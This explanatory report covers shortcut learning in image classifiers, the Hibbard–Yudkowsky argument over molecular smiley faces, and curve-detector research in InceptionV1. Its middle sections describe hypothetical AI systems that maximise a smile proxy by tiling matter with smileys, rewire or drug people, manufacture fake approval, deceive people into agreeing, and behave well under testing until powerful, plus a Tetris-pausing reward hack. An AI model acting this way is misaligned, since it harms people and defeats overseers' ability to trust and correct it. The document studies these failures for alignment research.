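# Superficial Feature Similarity in Image Classifiers: Smiley Faces, Human Smiles and Learned Categories

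## How an image classifier decides that two pictures are alike

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "cat" or "smiling person". Nobody writes out the rule it follows; a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels people have given to a set of pictures. The resulting rule depends on whatever visual properties helped to sort those pictures, and things that people would never group together can share such properties. A drawn smiley and a smiling woman both have an upturned arc below two spots. Writers on AI safety have used the example of tiny molecular smiley faces to argue over whether a classifier trained on photographs of people would count the drawing as a smile, and what a machine would make if its task were to produce as much as possible of whatever the classifier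 counts. Parts of these questions can be measured in real networks.

### From pixels to a class score

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks. Such a network receives a picture as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, also called units, and each neuron is a number computed from the numbers in the previous layer. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the internal workings of a classifier called InceptionV1, describes how the network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The network is called convolutional because it applies the same small grid of weights, five by five for instance, at every position in the picture, so a pattern that produces a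 high activation in one corner also produces it in the others.

A weighted sum of this kind works as a pattern detector. If the positive weights lie along an arc and the weights around it are negative, the total is high when the incoming signals lie along the arc and low when they lie elsewhere. The next layer combines the detectors' outputs in the same way, so the patterns become more elaborate with depth. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that the same network, also called GoogLeNet, detects edges first, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. One neuron that Olah and colleagues traced responds to cars, with positive weights for windows in the upper part of its patch of the image and for wheels in the lower part. Earlier layers contain neurons for curves, which according to *Curve Detectors*, an article on InceptionV1, respond the same way whatever the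 curve's brightness, texture or colour. A neuron like that could respond equally to a line of ink and the edge of a lip.

A feature is a property of the image that the network has learned to measure, such as the presence of an upward arc. Often a single neuron measures it, but sometimes a weighted combination of several neurons does. A neuron does not always correspond to a single feature. Olah and colleagues found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they acknowledge that many researchers doubt whether the more abstract features are what they seem. The list of all activations in a layer is that layer's representation of the picture, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The last step of the classifier, the readout, multiplies each feature in the final representation by a weight and adds the results into a score for each class.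 The classifier picks the class with the highest score. With only two classes, one score and a threshold are enough.

### Similarity depends on the layer

Nothing in this procedure compares one picture with another. People who want to know how similar two pictures are "to the network" have to take the two representations and compare them, and the usual yardstick is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers when one draws them as arrows from the origin:

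cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and two at right angles have a cosine of 0. The cosine doesn't depend on length, so a faint and a strong version of the same pattern count as identical.

Each layer has its own representation, so how similar two pictures are depends on the layer. In early layers, where the axes stand for edges and patches of colour, a cat and a dog in the same pose on the same sofa are close together. Near the readout they should be far apart, since the readout can only draw a flat boundary and training has pushed the network to put the classes on opposite sides of it. Majhi (2026), in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, measured this on a 56-layer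 network and a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For pairs of classes, he counted how many of each image's five nearest neighbours came from the wrong class. The share fell from 36% at the start of the network to 3% just before the readout. Cats and dogs were slow to separate. On a different measure of overlap, where 1 is what random labels would give and 0 is full separation, they still scored 0.53 at the end, against an average of 0.18 for all pairs.

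The gap between layers also appears when a picture changes class. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes measurements on images from a diffusion model, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it to produce a new one. At a certain noise level, the new picture abruptly falls into a different class, and its class scores become much less similar to the original's. Around that point, the early layers show the closest match between the two pictures, apparently because the model reuses the original's edges and patches to compose a different object.

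### A worked example with three features

The following example is invented. It supposes a network whose final representation has only three features, each running from 0 to 1.

| Picture | Upward arc | Two spots above it | Skin texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human smile | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Human frown | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Drawn smiley | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

For the smile and the frown, the sum of products is 0.08 + 0.81 + 1.00 = 1.89. The lengths are √2.45 ≈ 1.565 and √1.82 ≈ 1.349, so the cosine is 1.89 / (1.565 × 1.349) ≈ 0.90. For the smile and the smiley, the sum is 0.80 + 0.90 + 0 = 1.70, the smiley's length is √2 ≈ 1.414, and the cosine is about 0.77. By this measure the human smile is closer to the frown than to the smiley, which is what most people would want, since the smile and the frown are both photographs of a face and differ only in the mouth.

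These cosines depend on the scale of each feature, which can change without affecting how the classifier sorts pictures if the readout weights change to match. Suppose the network measured skin texture on a scale ten times smaller, so that 1.0 became 0.1, and the readout multiplied texture by a weight ten times larger. Every class score would stay the same, but the cosine between smile and frown would drop to 0.82 and the cosine between smile and smiley would rise to 0.99, making the smile closer to the smiley than to the frown and reversing the original order.

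Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that cosine similarity can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale in simple linear models, such as those that recommend films or products. One common training objective leaves the scale of each feature free, and an extreme but permissible choice of scales makes every item similar only to itself. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, attributes the problem to the training rather than the cosine. He argues that the scales are no longer free if training forces every representation to have length 1, as it does in networks such as CLIP, which matches images with captions. But he concedes that deep networks trained without this constraint are exposed to the problem, and that rescaling their representations to length 1 afterwards does not fix it. A cosine taken from an ordinary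 classifier is therefore rather weak evidence of how it will sort a new picture, and predicting that requires looking at the readout.

So take the original numbers and train a readout on two pictures only, the human smile (label: smile) and the human frown (label: not a smile). Many flat boundaries separate two points. A standard choice is the one with the widest margin, which stays as far as possible from both. It lies halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them, and its weights follow the difference between the two pictures:

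(0.8, 0.9, 1.0) − (0.1, 0.9, 1.0) = (0.7, 0, 0)

The readout gives weight only to the arc. The spots and the skin are the same in both training pictures, so they do not help tell the two apart, and the skin texture that greatly lowered the smiley's cosine similarity does not affect the decision. With the weights scaled to (1, 0, 0), the rule is "arc above 0.45". The human smile scores 0.8. The smiley was not in the training data, but it counts as a smile under this rule and scores higher than the human smile, at 1.0.

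Now consider the weights (1, 0, 1), which add arc and texture together, with a threshold of 1.45.

| Picture | Arc alone, threshold 0.45 | Arc plus texture, threshold 1.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Human smile | 0.8: smile | 1.8: smile |
| Human frown | 0.1: not a smile | 1.1: not a smile |
| Drawn smiley | 1.0: smile | 1.0: not a smile |

This rule also gets both training labels right, but unlike the other rule, it rejects the smiley. Because the two rules agree on all the training data, the labels can't show which rule a classifier "should" have learned.

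### Inductive bias and shortcuts

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the labeled training data equally well. In the example, it is the preference for a wide margin, which favors the arc-only boundary. That boundary leaves a gap of 0.7 between the two pictures, while the slanted boundary for arc plus texture leaves a gap of only about 0.5.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) lists several sources of the bias in real networks: the architecture, the training data, the measure of error that training reduces and the procedure that reduces it. Its example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images, since the network could sort them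 by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, which was lower for the smaller moons. People go by shape, but the network went by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes around. A convolutional network's architecture would have ruled out the position rule, because it applies the same weights everywhere in the image.

The ordinary test did not reveal this problem. Engineers usually test a network on labelled pictures they held back from training, but these come from the training distribution, meaning they are the same kind of images as the training examples. On them, sorting by position works as well as sorting by shape. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule like sorting by position a shortcut. It succeeds on the training distribution but fails on inputs that are out of distribution, because it relies on a cue that people would not count as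 defining the class. One of their cases is a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It was using marks that identified the hospital, such as a metal token on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a feature indicates the label from how easily a network can extract it. They generated artificial data with two features and made the less reliable one easier to extract by amplifying its signal. With enough amplification, networks relied on it far more than an optimal classifier would. Linear models showed almost none of this bias, but a single nonlinear layer introduced it and further layers made it worse. The effect also appeared with simple pictures of a circle and a square whose colours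 indicated the class. A standard convolutional network favoured the colour of the larger shape even when the smaller shape's colour was more reliable. These experiments show that reliability alone does not determine which features a network uses, but because they used toy data, they do not establish which features a network trained on photographs of faces would favour.

Whether the arc is a shortcut depends on what the person who ordered the classifier meant by "smile". For a program that sorts emoji, accepting the smiley is correct. If the intended category is smiling people, the arc alone is a shortcut, and the obvious repair is to add the smiley to the training set with the label "not a smile". The arc-only rule then no longer fits, because the human smile's arc value of 0.8 lies between the two negatives' values of 0.1 and 1.0. This one extra example moves the rule most of the way to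 the sensible alternative, with widest-margin weights of roughly (1, −0.09, 0.89) that put nearly as much weight on skin as on the arc.

### Two senses of alignment

The repaired rule classifies all three pictures as people do. We can call this distributional alignment, meaning that the learned category matches the human one on a given range of inputs. A claim of alignment has to specify that range, because a classifier can match people on photographs but not on drawings, and testing it only on photographs would not reveal the mismatch.

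The repaired score sorted every example correctly, but a system that could make any picture and had to maximize that score would produce a full-strength arc in skin texture with no eyes, (1, 0, 1). That picture scores 1.89, the highest score possible with these three features, while the human smile scores about 1.61. Eyes slightly lower the score because the smiley had a slightly higher value for the two-spot feature than the human faces did.

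Goal-level alignment means that the learned category still matches the human one when a system acts to make the category's score high. The worry also applies to real systems. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that label abstract patterns "guitar" with high certainty, including some that look like white noise to people. They also cite a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing instead of learning to play. From the smiley argument onwards, this report applies two tests to each case: whether the learned category matches the human one on familiar and new inputs, and whether it still matches once it is the target. The difficulty of the second test depends on which inputs the system can select or create. A program that picks the highest-scoring picture from a family photo album will probably return a smiling relative, even under the arc-only rule, but one that can set every pixel could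 produce the strip of skin instead.

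## The argument over tiny molecular smiley faces

The smiley example began as an objection to a plan by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, for making very intelligent machines safe. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected fixed laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine could look for loopholes. He preferred to give machines values that would steer what they learned, as pain and hunger steer what animals learn.

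Under Hibbard's plan, engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behaviour had led to it. Hibbard also wanted the machines to predict people's future happiness and to value their health and wealth. He warned against reducing all this to one number, such as average happiness, because the deaths of unhappy people might raise the average. The later argument centred on smiles, which were only one part of the plan.

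Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, quoted the plan in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter he circulated in draft in 2006. He asked whether a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any person) with such values would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. A machine that can arrange matter molecule by molecule could produce smiles without people. If its recogniser accepts a smiley a few molecules across, the matter in one person would be enough for an enormous number of these smileys.

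Hibbard (2006) replied in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers* that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, which would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular smileys. He accused Yudkowsky of assuming a poor implementation that failed at distinctions any person finds trivial.

Yudkowsky (2006), in a reply under the same heading, wrote that "The AI *is* the code". The machine does not review its values before adopting them, so its intelligence does not correct them. He added that a network the size of a galaxy would have learned the same wrong rule from the same examples. This is a good answer to the idea that a superintelligence would notice the mistake and fix it, but a weaker one to Hibbard's forecast that engineers would have excellent recognisers by the time they could build a superintelligence. However, the forecast doesn't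 fit the 2001 plan very well, because in that plan the recogniser comes from the "relatively simple machines" of the first step.

### The argument of "Magical Categories"

Yudkowsky developed the objection in *Magical Categories* (2008), an essay that starts from Hibbard's word "trivial". A program can trivially tell two pictures apart by comparing them pixel by pixel until it finds a difference, but classifying them is harder. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 65,536 pixels, and none of them marks it as a good example of a smile. It is a good example only relative to some concept, which the machine has to infer from pictures that people have labelled.

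Yudkowsky illustrates how this can go wrong with a story about the US Army. Researchers collected 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it sorted the other half perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, the network did no better than chance. The tank photographs came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

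Yudkowsky says he never found an original source for the story and that it may not be true, so it is best read as a parable. The pneumonia detector that relied on hospital marks is a better example of the same failure. Hibbard objected in 2006 that he never proposed using neural networks like the army's. Yudkowsky replied that the problem affects learning from labelled examples in general, and that anyone can escape criticism by appealing to an unspecified "different algorithm".

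The essay centres on two datasets. The first, which the machine encounters while it is still weak, contains three human smiles labelled positive and eight negatives: four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car. The second contains eleven things the machine encounters once it is a superintelligence, including a new smile, two galaxies, two nanofactories and two molecular smileys. Yudkowsky compares two ways to classify the items in both datasets.

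| Item | Label in the first dataset | Category the designer wants | Rival category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human smiles | positive | in | in |
| Frowns, cats, boat, car | negative | out | out |
| Galaxies, nanofactories | none | out | out |
| Molecular smileys | none | out | in |

Both categories fit every label, just as the arc-only rule and the arc-plus-texture rule did in the three-feature example. There are 2,048 ways to sort the eleven new items into positive and negative, and the first dataset logically rules out none of them. The machine's sorting depends on how it learns, and is correct only if it matches what the designer wanted.

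An earlier version of the example, in the emails of June 2006, used dogs, cats, boats and cars as negative examples and had no frowns. A machine could have fitted those labels with the rule "human face", since every human face in the data was smiling. The frowns in the 2008 version exclude that rule, but neither dataset includes labeled drawings or models of faces, which is the omission that matters to the argument.

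### How many concepts fit the data

Yudkowsky counts the possible concepts, where a concept is any way to divide all possible images into positive and negative ones. A two-by-two black-and-white image has 4 pixels, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible images. Each image can be in or out of the concept, which gives 2^16 = 65,536 possible concepts.

For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, the number of possible images is 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits when written out. The number of possible concepts is 2 raised to that power:

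2^(2^65,536)

Each new label halves the number of concepts that still fit. Narrowing them to one would therefore take 2^65,536 labelled images, one for every image that could exist. Until then, exactly half of the concepts that fit the labels accept any given unlabelled image, so a learner that picked among them at random would do no better than a coin toss on new images. Yudkowsky concludes that learning from labelled examples is almost entirely a matter of inductive bias.

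The conclusion follows, but it doesn't show that a machine would choose the category that includes the smileys. To show that, Yudkowsky needs a second premise, that the machine's bias differs from the designer's intentions in the cases that matter. He supports this premise with an argument about what kind of category "smile" is.

He points out that someone sorting artworks might say the *Mona Lisa* is obviously smiling, although she is only paint, because a painted smile counts for that purpose. Hibbard rejects the molecular smiley just as quickly because he knows what he wants his machine to do, and to him the judgement feels like plain perception. What counts as a smile depends on the purpose, and the pixels don't contain that information. A machine that accepts both the woman and the drawing sees them correctly but has learned a category suited to sorting artworks.

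An engineer could add labels for paintings, statues and smileys, much as one extra label repaired the rule in the three-feature example. Yudkowsky replies that people can label only the cases they have thought of. His example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was bitterly disputed. A machine trained on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not learn whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece had to consider such a case, so the considerations it raises would not affect how anyone labeled the pictures.

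Yudkowsky blames two habits for the confidence of people like Hibbard. They underestimate how many of their own values go into a concept, because they don't notice themselves applying those values. And when they find an option absurd, they expect a very intelligent machine to find it absurd too.

### Three claims that people run together

Much of the dispute comes from treating the following claims as one.

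| Claim | Does Yudkowsky make it? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination: the machine cannot tell a smiley from a human smile | No | Any measurable difference between the two |
| Category: what the machine has learned to count as a smile includes both | Yes, as a serious danger | A learner that sorts new cases as people would |
| Goal: even a perfect smile category would be a bad thing to maximise | Yes | A good outcome from maximising smiles without limit |

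Hibbard's "not be fooled" sounds like a reply to the claim that a superintelligence could not tell smileys from smiles, which Yudkowsky had never made. In the exchange that followed, Yudkowsky agreed that it could. He objected to Hibbard's phrase "recognize as accurately as any human" because it suggests that the right answer is a feature of the data, and he proposed "classify in the same way humans do" instead. Hibbard (2006) accepted that wording as better in a longer message of 15 June.

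Hibbard responded to the category claim in the new wording. He wrote that people constantly rely on agreement with each other about what belongs in a category, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn the same categories if its reward for classifying depended on agreement with people. People agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley is not a human being. He called Yudkowsky's scenario inconsistent because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a human from a smiley.

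Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, made a related objection in the comments on *Magical Categories*. He thought that intelligence requires being able to form deep and reliable abstractions. In his view, a superintelligence might turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, but not because it had failed to distinguish smiling faces from happy people. "It's not that stupid," he wrote. Legg agreed with Yudkowsky that maximising happy faces was a poor idea because the goal was too shallow. His objection therefore applies only to explaining the disaster as a failure of understanding, not to the claim about goals.

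Yudkowsky replied that the issue was classification, not differentiation. Any intelligent machine would distinguish the smile of a person with half their face burned off from an ordinary smile, but that does not settle whether it is a positive or a negative case. Deep abstractions do not settle it either, because several apply to the same thing. An apple, for example, is a red object, a product of evolution and an economic good. He added that Legg's point works against Hibbard, because a machine rewarded for smiling faces will go on pursuing smiles even if it never confuses them with happiness.

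That last remark, about the goal claim, is stronger than the remark about apples. The apple example proves only that a machine could form more than one category, not which one a learner would form from photographs of smiling people. Legg could answer that a good learner would find the same abstraction that people find. That answer would not address the point about reward, because understanding what smiles normally indicate does not change what the machine is rewarded for.

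When a later commenter took up Legg's argument, Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, wrote that a superintelligence unable to understand human values may make no sense. But a machine could be clever enough to design its superior successors, he argued, and still be unable to understand those values. The machines' values would then be in place before they understood human ones. This defence of the category claim depends on the order in which machines acquire their abilities.

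Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, attacked the scenario again in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, calling it the "Smiley Tiling Berserker". He also discussed the suggestion that a machine might make everyone happy by forcibly rewiring their brains. Loosemore wrote that we would call a person who proposed this insane, and asked why we would call a machine that proposed it superintelligent. The dispute is partly about the word "intelligence". Yudkowsky means the ability to reach goals, whatever they are, while Loosemore wants the word to include some sense about which goals are reasonable. Changing the definition would not make the machine less able to carry out the plan.

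Near the end of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard has a recogniser that accepts every facial expression Hibbard would call a smile and rejects all others. While weak, a machine seeking such smiles could get them only by pleasing its programmers, so it would seem to work. Once it had its own nanotechnology, it would take a human face, wire it into a permanent smile and make copies of it. The recogniser would work as intended throughout. The fault is in using smiles as a stand-in for happiness, and further training on smiles would not correct it.

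One commenter thought this account of the weak phase was too simple. A machine that wanted as many smiles as possible would get a negligible number from its programmers compared with what it could manufacture later, so its main reason to behave well would be to keep the programmers from interfering until then. On either account, good behaviour during testing is weak evidence of what the machine would do with more power.

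Another commenter found the smileys far less plausible than the tank story and suggested instead a machine that puts a drug in the water supply to make everyone content. The drug example arguably illustrates the goal claim better. The people in it really are content, so nobody can dismiss it as a mistake about what a human or a smile is.

### Learning from human agreement

Hibbard had already changed the 2001 plan by the time Yudkowsky criticised it. In his 2004 paper *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, he proposed that a machine should keep learning what human happiness is instead of receiving a fixed recogniser. One set of learning processes would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, rewarded by agreement from the people it currently recognised. Another set would learn how to act, rewarded by those people's happiness. Hibbard suggested that the machine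 might continue to count the dead at the lowest possible level of happiness, so that it would not gain from the deaths of unhappy people.

The amendment is a serious response to the category claim. If a new kind of object turns up, people can say whether it counts before the machine has made very many of them, and they can keep labelling after the machine leaves the laboratory. Their labels provide the information that the two datasets lack.

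Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the two plans. The machine would still have to learn what human agreement is, and it could then manufacture whatever it had learned to count as agreement. His example in 2006 was tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!", and in 2008 it was a horde of things that the machine would classify as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

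The wording of the 2004 paper allows this because the people whose agreement counts are those the machine already recognises as people. If its first idea of a person is slightly too wide, it can produce objects that fit the idea but aren't people, and their agreement will then help determine what counts as a person. Hibbard could reply that the first idea would be accurate enough to exclude such objects, and he may be right for a machine with modest powers. But even a machine that recognised agreement perfectly could still frighten or deceive real people into saying yes.

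In *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011), Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he knew, Hibbard had still not abandoned the proposal. This was only partly fair, because Hibbard had told him in June 2006 that he repudiated hard-wired recognition, though he also said he was not sure it would inevitably fail. Yudkowsky explained the disagreement much as he had before, arguing that someone who calls an outcome "stupid" is ranking it low in their own preferences while speaking as if stupidity were a property of the outcome. He nevertheless recommended that machines start by learning human values in detail, with further reflection on those values afterwards.

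A year later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a different error. He wrote that a machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley claim and called it "moot" given this admission. The admission is close to a concession of the goal claim, since the machine in his new scenario may identify satisfaction correctly and still cause trouble through its power to change people. The scenario is also similar to the commenter's drug in the water supply.

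Yudkowsky continued to use the smiley example in his 2015 contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, which describes a machine that learns its values from examples of happy, smiling humans. At first it makes existing people smile, and everyone takes this as proof that the method works. Later it invents molecular nanotechnology and covers the universe with smileys. Hibbard has since written about other problems. A June 2025 entry in his online notes, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, concerns calls for transparency about AI.

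### Turner's criticism and the replies

In 2024 the argument resumed in the comments on *Magical Categories*, over a passage about chess. Yudkowsky had coined the name "magical categories" for simple words that people expect to supply everything a machine's design needs. His absurd example was a chess program consisting of a neural network trained on winning and losing sequences of moves. A reader pointed out that neural networks now play chess well, but thought this didn't affect the main argument. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed. He wrote that the simple words had turned out to work and that Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic about inductive biases.

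The chess example supports Turner only in part. The rules of chess define a win in every possible position, including ones no one has ever seen, so there is always a correct label, but no such rules exist for happiness. The success of networks at chess is evidence that they can generalise well from examples, which many people doubted in 2008, but it does not show how they would classify cases that people themselves have not yet decided how to classify.

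Turner's criticism of the concept count is more important. He argued that the essay uses the huge number of possible concepts to suggest that machines will generalise badly, and that such arguments are wrong or at least irrelevant. Half of all the concepts that fit a set of labelled cat photographs reject any given new photograph of a cat, so using the count that way would wrongly imply that trained networks often fail to recognise new cats. In fact they recognise them very well, so they evidently do not choose at random among the concepts that fit.

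But Yudkowsky had made the same point himself. He used the count to show that what a network learns depends on its inductive bias, and Turner thinks he expected too little of that bias. Experiments can settle this disagreement, but the count can't, and some of the toy networks described earlier did learn the wrong cue. A network's bias can be good enough for it to recognise cats and still lead it to classify drawings differently from people.

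Turner also bet that a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, would not make the mistake about the molecular smiley. He asked one, and it gave the answer Yudkowsky would want.

Paul Crowley, another commenter, replied that this was just what Yudkowsky would have predicted. Developers train such models to produce answers that human raters like, and raters like to hear that molecular smileys are bad. A model that cannot yet interfere with its own rewards can earn them only by answering well. Others objected that Crowley was assuming that training produces a system that aims to obtain reward, an assumption Turner rejects. Turner thinks training shapes a model's habits, which need not include any interest in reward.

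Another reply was that a model has to learn a category that depends on many human values to produce answers that people rate highly. Yudkowsky had said that training data could not fully convey this kind of category, yet the model seems to have learned a good part of it. A defender of the essay answered that nobody had doubted that a capable machine could work out what people approve of, and that the difficulty is making that category the machine's goal.

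The essay is less clear on this than its defenders suggest. Yudkowsky wrote in it that the real problem was "one of communication", meaning how to convey the boundaries of categories such as "good". If so, a model that has learned those boundaries has solved part of the problem. Later defenders more often say that the machine will know what people want but will not care. That is a different problem, and a correct answer to a question about smileys is irrelevant to it.

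Turner's test is therefore evidence against the category claim, but rather weak evidence, because it consisted of one question to one model. The example had been on the internet for well over a decade, in essays and arguments explaining why the smiley does not count, and the model's training data probably included some of them. The test also provides little evidence about the learner in the essay, which sees three smiles and eight other pictures. A language model learns from text in which people give reasons for their categories, so its success may be due as much to better data as to a better inductive bias. Katja Grace's evidence, the realism of computer-generated faces, is more closely related to pictures.

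The order of events does favour Hibbard and Turner. Language models could explain what was wrong with molecular smileys long before any machine could build them. Hibbard forecast roughly this order in 2006, while Bensinger worried about the reverse. Engineers reviving Hibbard's plan could now use such a model as the recogniser, and it would reject the smiley. But everybody already knows about that case, and the engineers would still have to find out what else the model accepts when a more powerful system searches for whatever it scores most highly.

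## What curve detectors in a vision network respond to

The three-feature example assumed a network that measures upward arcs. InceptionV1, the classifier described earlier, contains curve detectors, neurons that do something close to this. Researchers have tested in unusual detail what these neurons respond to. Their results mostly support the premise of the smiley argument, that the same curve detector can have a high activation for a human mouth and for a molecule bent into a grin. There is much less support for the conclusion that the network, and any machine that relies on it, will therefore treat the two as the same kind of thing, because a classifier's answer also depends on everything between the curve detector and the class score.

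### Ten neurons in one layer

Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied a family of ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, and published their results in 2020. According to Olah and colleagues, these neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. InceptionV1 takes images 224 pixels wide, so a full circle of that radius would span about half the width. The neurons also respond to a wide range of other radii.

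Orientation, meaning the direction in which the arc opens, matters much more. Each neuron activates most strongly at one orientation and less as the arc turns away from it. Together the ten neurons cover the full range of orientations, apart from a few gaps. A smile-shaped arc should therefore excite different neurons in the family than a frown-shaped arc does.

The network learned to detect curves even though its training rewarded only correct labels for photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every serious vision network they examined carefully, including AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They call this evidence anecdotal because they had not yet compared networks systematically.

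### Testing whether the neurons detect curves

Photographs of clocks produce some of the highest activations in neuron 379, the member of the family that Cammarata's team examined most closely. The neuron might therefore respond to clocks, or to something else that tends to accompany curves, so the team used several kinds of test to distinguish these possibilities from a response to curves themselves.

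In feature visualisation, a program repeatedly changes the pixels of a picture in whatever direction raises a neuron's activation. For the curve detectors, it produced curves every time, even with an added term that rewarded variety among the pictures. Everything in the final picture is there because it raised the activation, so this is good evidence that curves cause the activation and don't merely accompany the cause. But the method finds only what activates a neuron most, so it could miss something unrelated to curves that activates the neuron moderately.

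The same pictures show what a system would make if its goal were to excite one of these neurons. They contain an arc with bright, contrasting colours on either side and short lines at right angles to it, but no mouth or face. The team offers several explanations for the short lines and favours none of them. A curve detector would be a very poor stand-in for smiles as a target, though nobody proposed using one by itself.

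To learn about moderate activations, the team looked at fragments of ImageNet photographs from every level of activation and found that their contents changed with the level. The lowest row in the table refers to the neuron's total before the network replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Level for neuron 379 | What the fragments mostly contain |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves close to the preferred orientation |
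| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly turned or broken by an angle |
| Near zero | Straight lines, no arcs, or curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 fragments by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. His groups matched different levels of activation quite cleanly.

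Strong activations are very rare. Neuron 379 activates above zero in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Once the team adjusted for how common each activation level is, it found that in most of the cases Cammarata had labelled as curves, the neuron responded weakly or not at all. The team attributes this partly to labelling errors and partly to the rarity of clear curves. It did not report what share of all curves the neuron detects, because doubtful labels would have dominated the figure. Instead, it weighted each case by the size of the activation. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's total output.

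Nearly half the output therefore came from images that a careful person had not labelled as curves. The team traced the activation back by multiplying each neuron in the previous layer by its weight, and found faint curves in many of these images. Cammarata had been looking at curves for so long that he was seeing afterimages, so he may well have missed some. This explanation is plausible but slightly circular, because the team used the network's own earlier neurons to decide whether a curve was present.

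The remaining tests don't depend on anyone's labels. When the team rotated photographs that activated one curve detector, its response fell along a bell-shaped curve while the next detector in the family became more active, as would be expected if the ten neurons detect the same shape at different orientations.

The team also drew artificial curves and varied their orientation and radius. The drawings raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for ImageNet images. A curve therefore needs no surrounding object to produce a very strong response, and a smiley's mouth is this sort of curve. The result doesn't show that a drawing excites the neuron more than the best photograph does, because most of the images in the average lack a suitable curve. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

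Curve detectors also respond to approximate curves, and respond more strongly the closer the match. Straight edges produced a partial response over a narrow range of orientations, which makes sense because a straight line is a curve with an infinite radius. Angles produced a response when one of their two sides lined up with the preferred curve, and a stronger one when the whole corner resembled it. Rounding off the corner increased the response further.

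Their response is also less smooth than this suggests. Barely noticeable changes in orientation or radius sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. The team varied only these two properties and suspected that a search over all the pixels would find worse cases. Anyone who used a curve detector as part of a machine's goal would have to worry about inputs like these as well as drawn smileys.

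### How earlier layers build a curve detector

Curve detectors are built from simpler neurons that detect short edges at particular angles. Later neurons combine these edges into rough lines, then proper lines and small curves, and finally the curves of mixed3b. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, gives this outline in his Alignment Newsletter summary of the later article *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021).

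In the last step, a five-by-five grid of weights connects each earlier detector to each later one. The positive weights follow the arc, as in the pattern detector described above, and the incoming signals represent short pieces of line or curve. For a smile-shaped arc, these pieces slope down on the left, run level at the bottom and slope up on the right. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the arc.

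These negative weights help distinguish smiles from frowns. In the two layers before mixed3b, curve detectors also respond weakly to their preferred arc turned upside down, so a detector for smile-shaped arcs responds slightly to frown-shaped ones. In mixed3b, the detector doesn't respond to frown-shaped arcs, because they push its total below zero. The arc feature in the three-feature example, which was high for the smile and low for the frown, is therefore fairly similar to a real neuron.

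The team then checked its account by building replacement curve detectors. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. Shah writes that one of the researchers chose the weights without looking at the original network. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, but many neurons are rotated copies of one another, so there is about 50 times less to explain. In *Curve Circuits*, the hand-built detectors approximated the natural ones on drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations.

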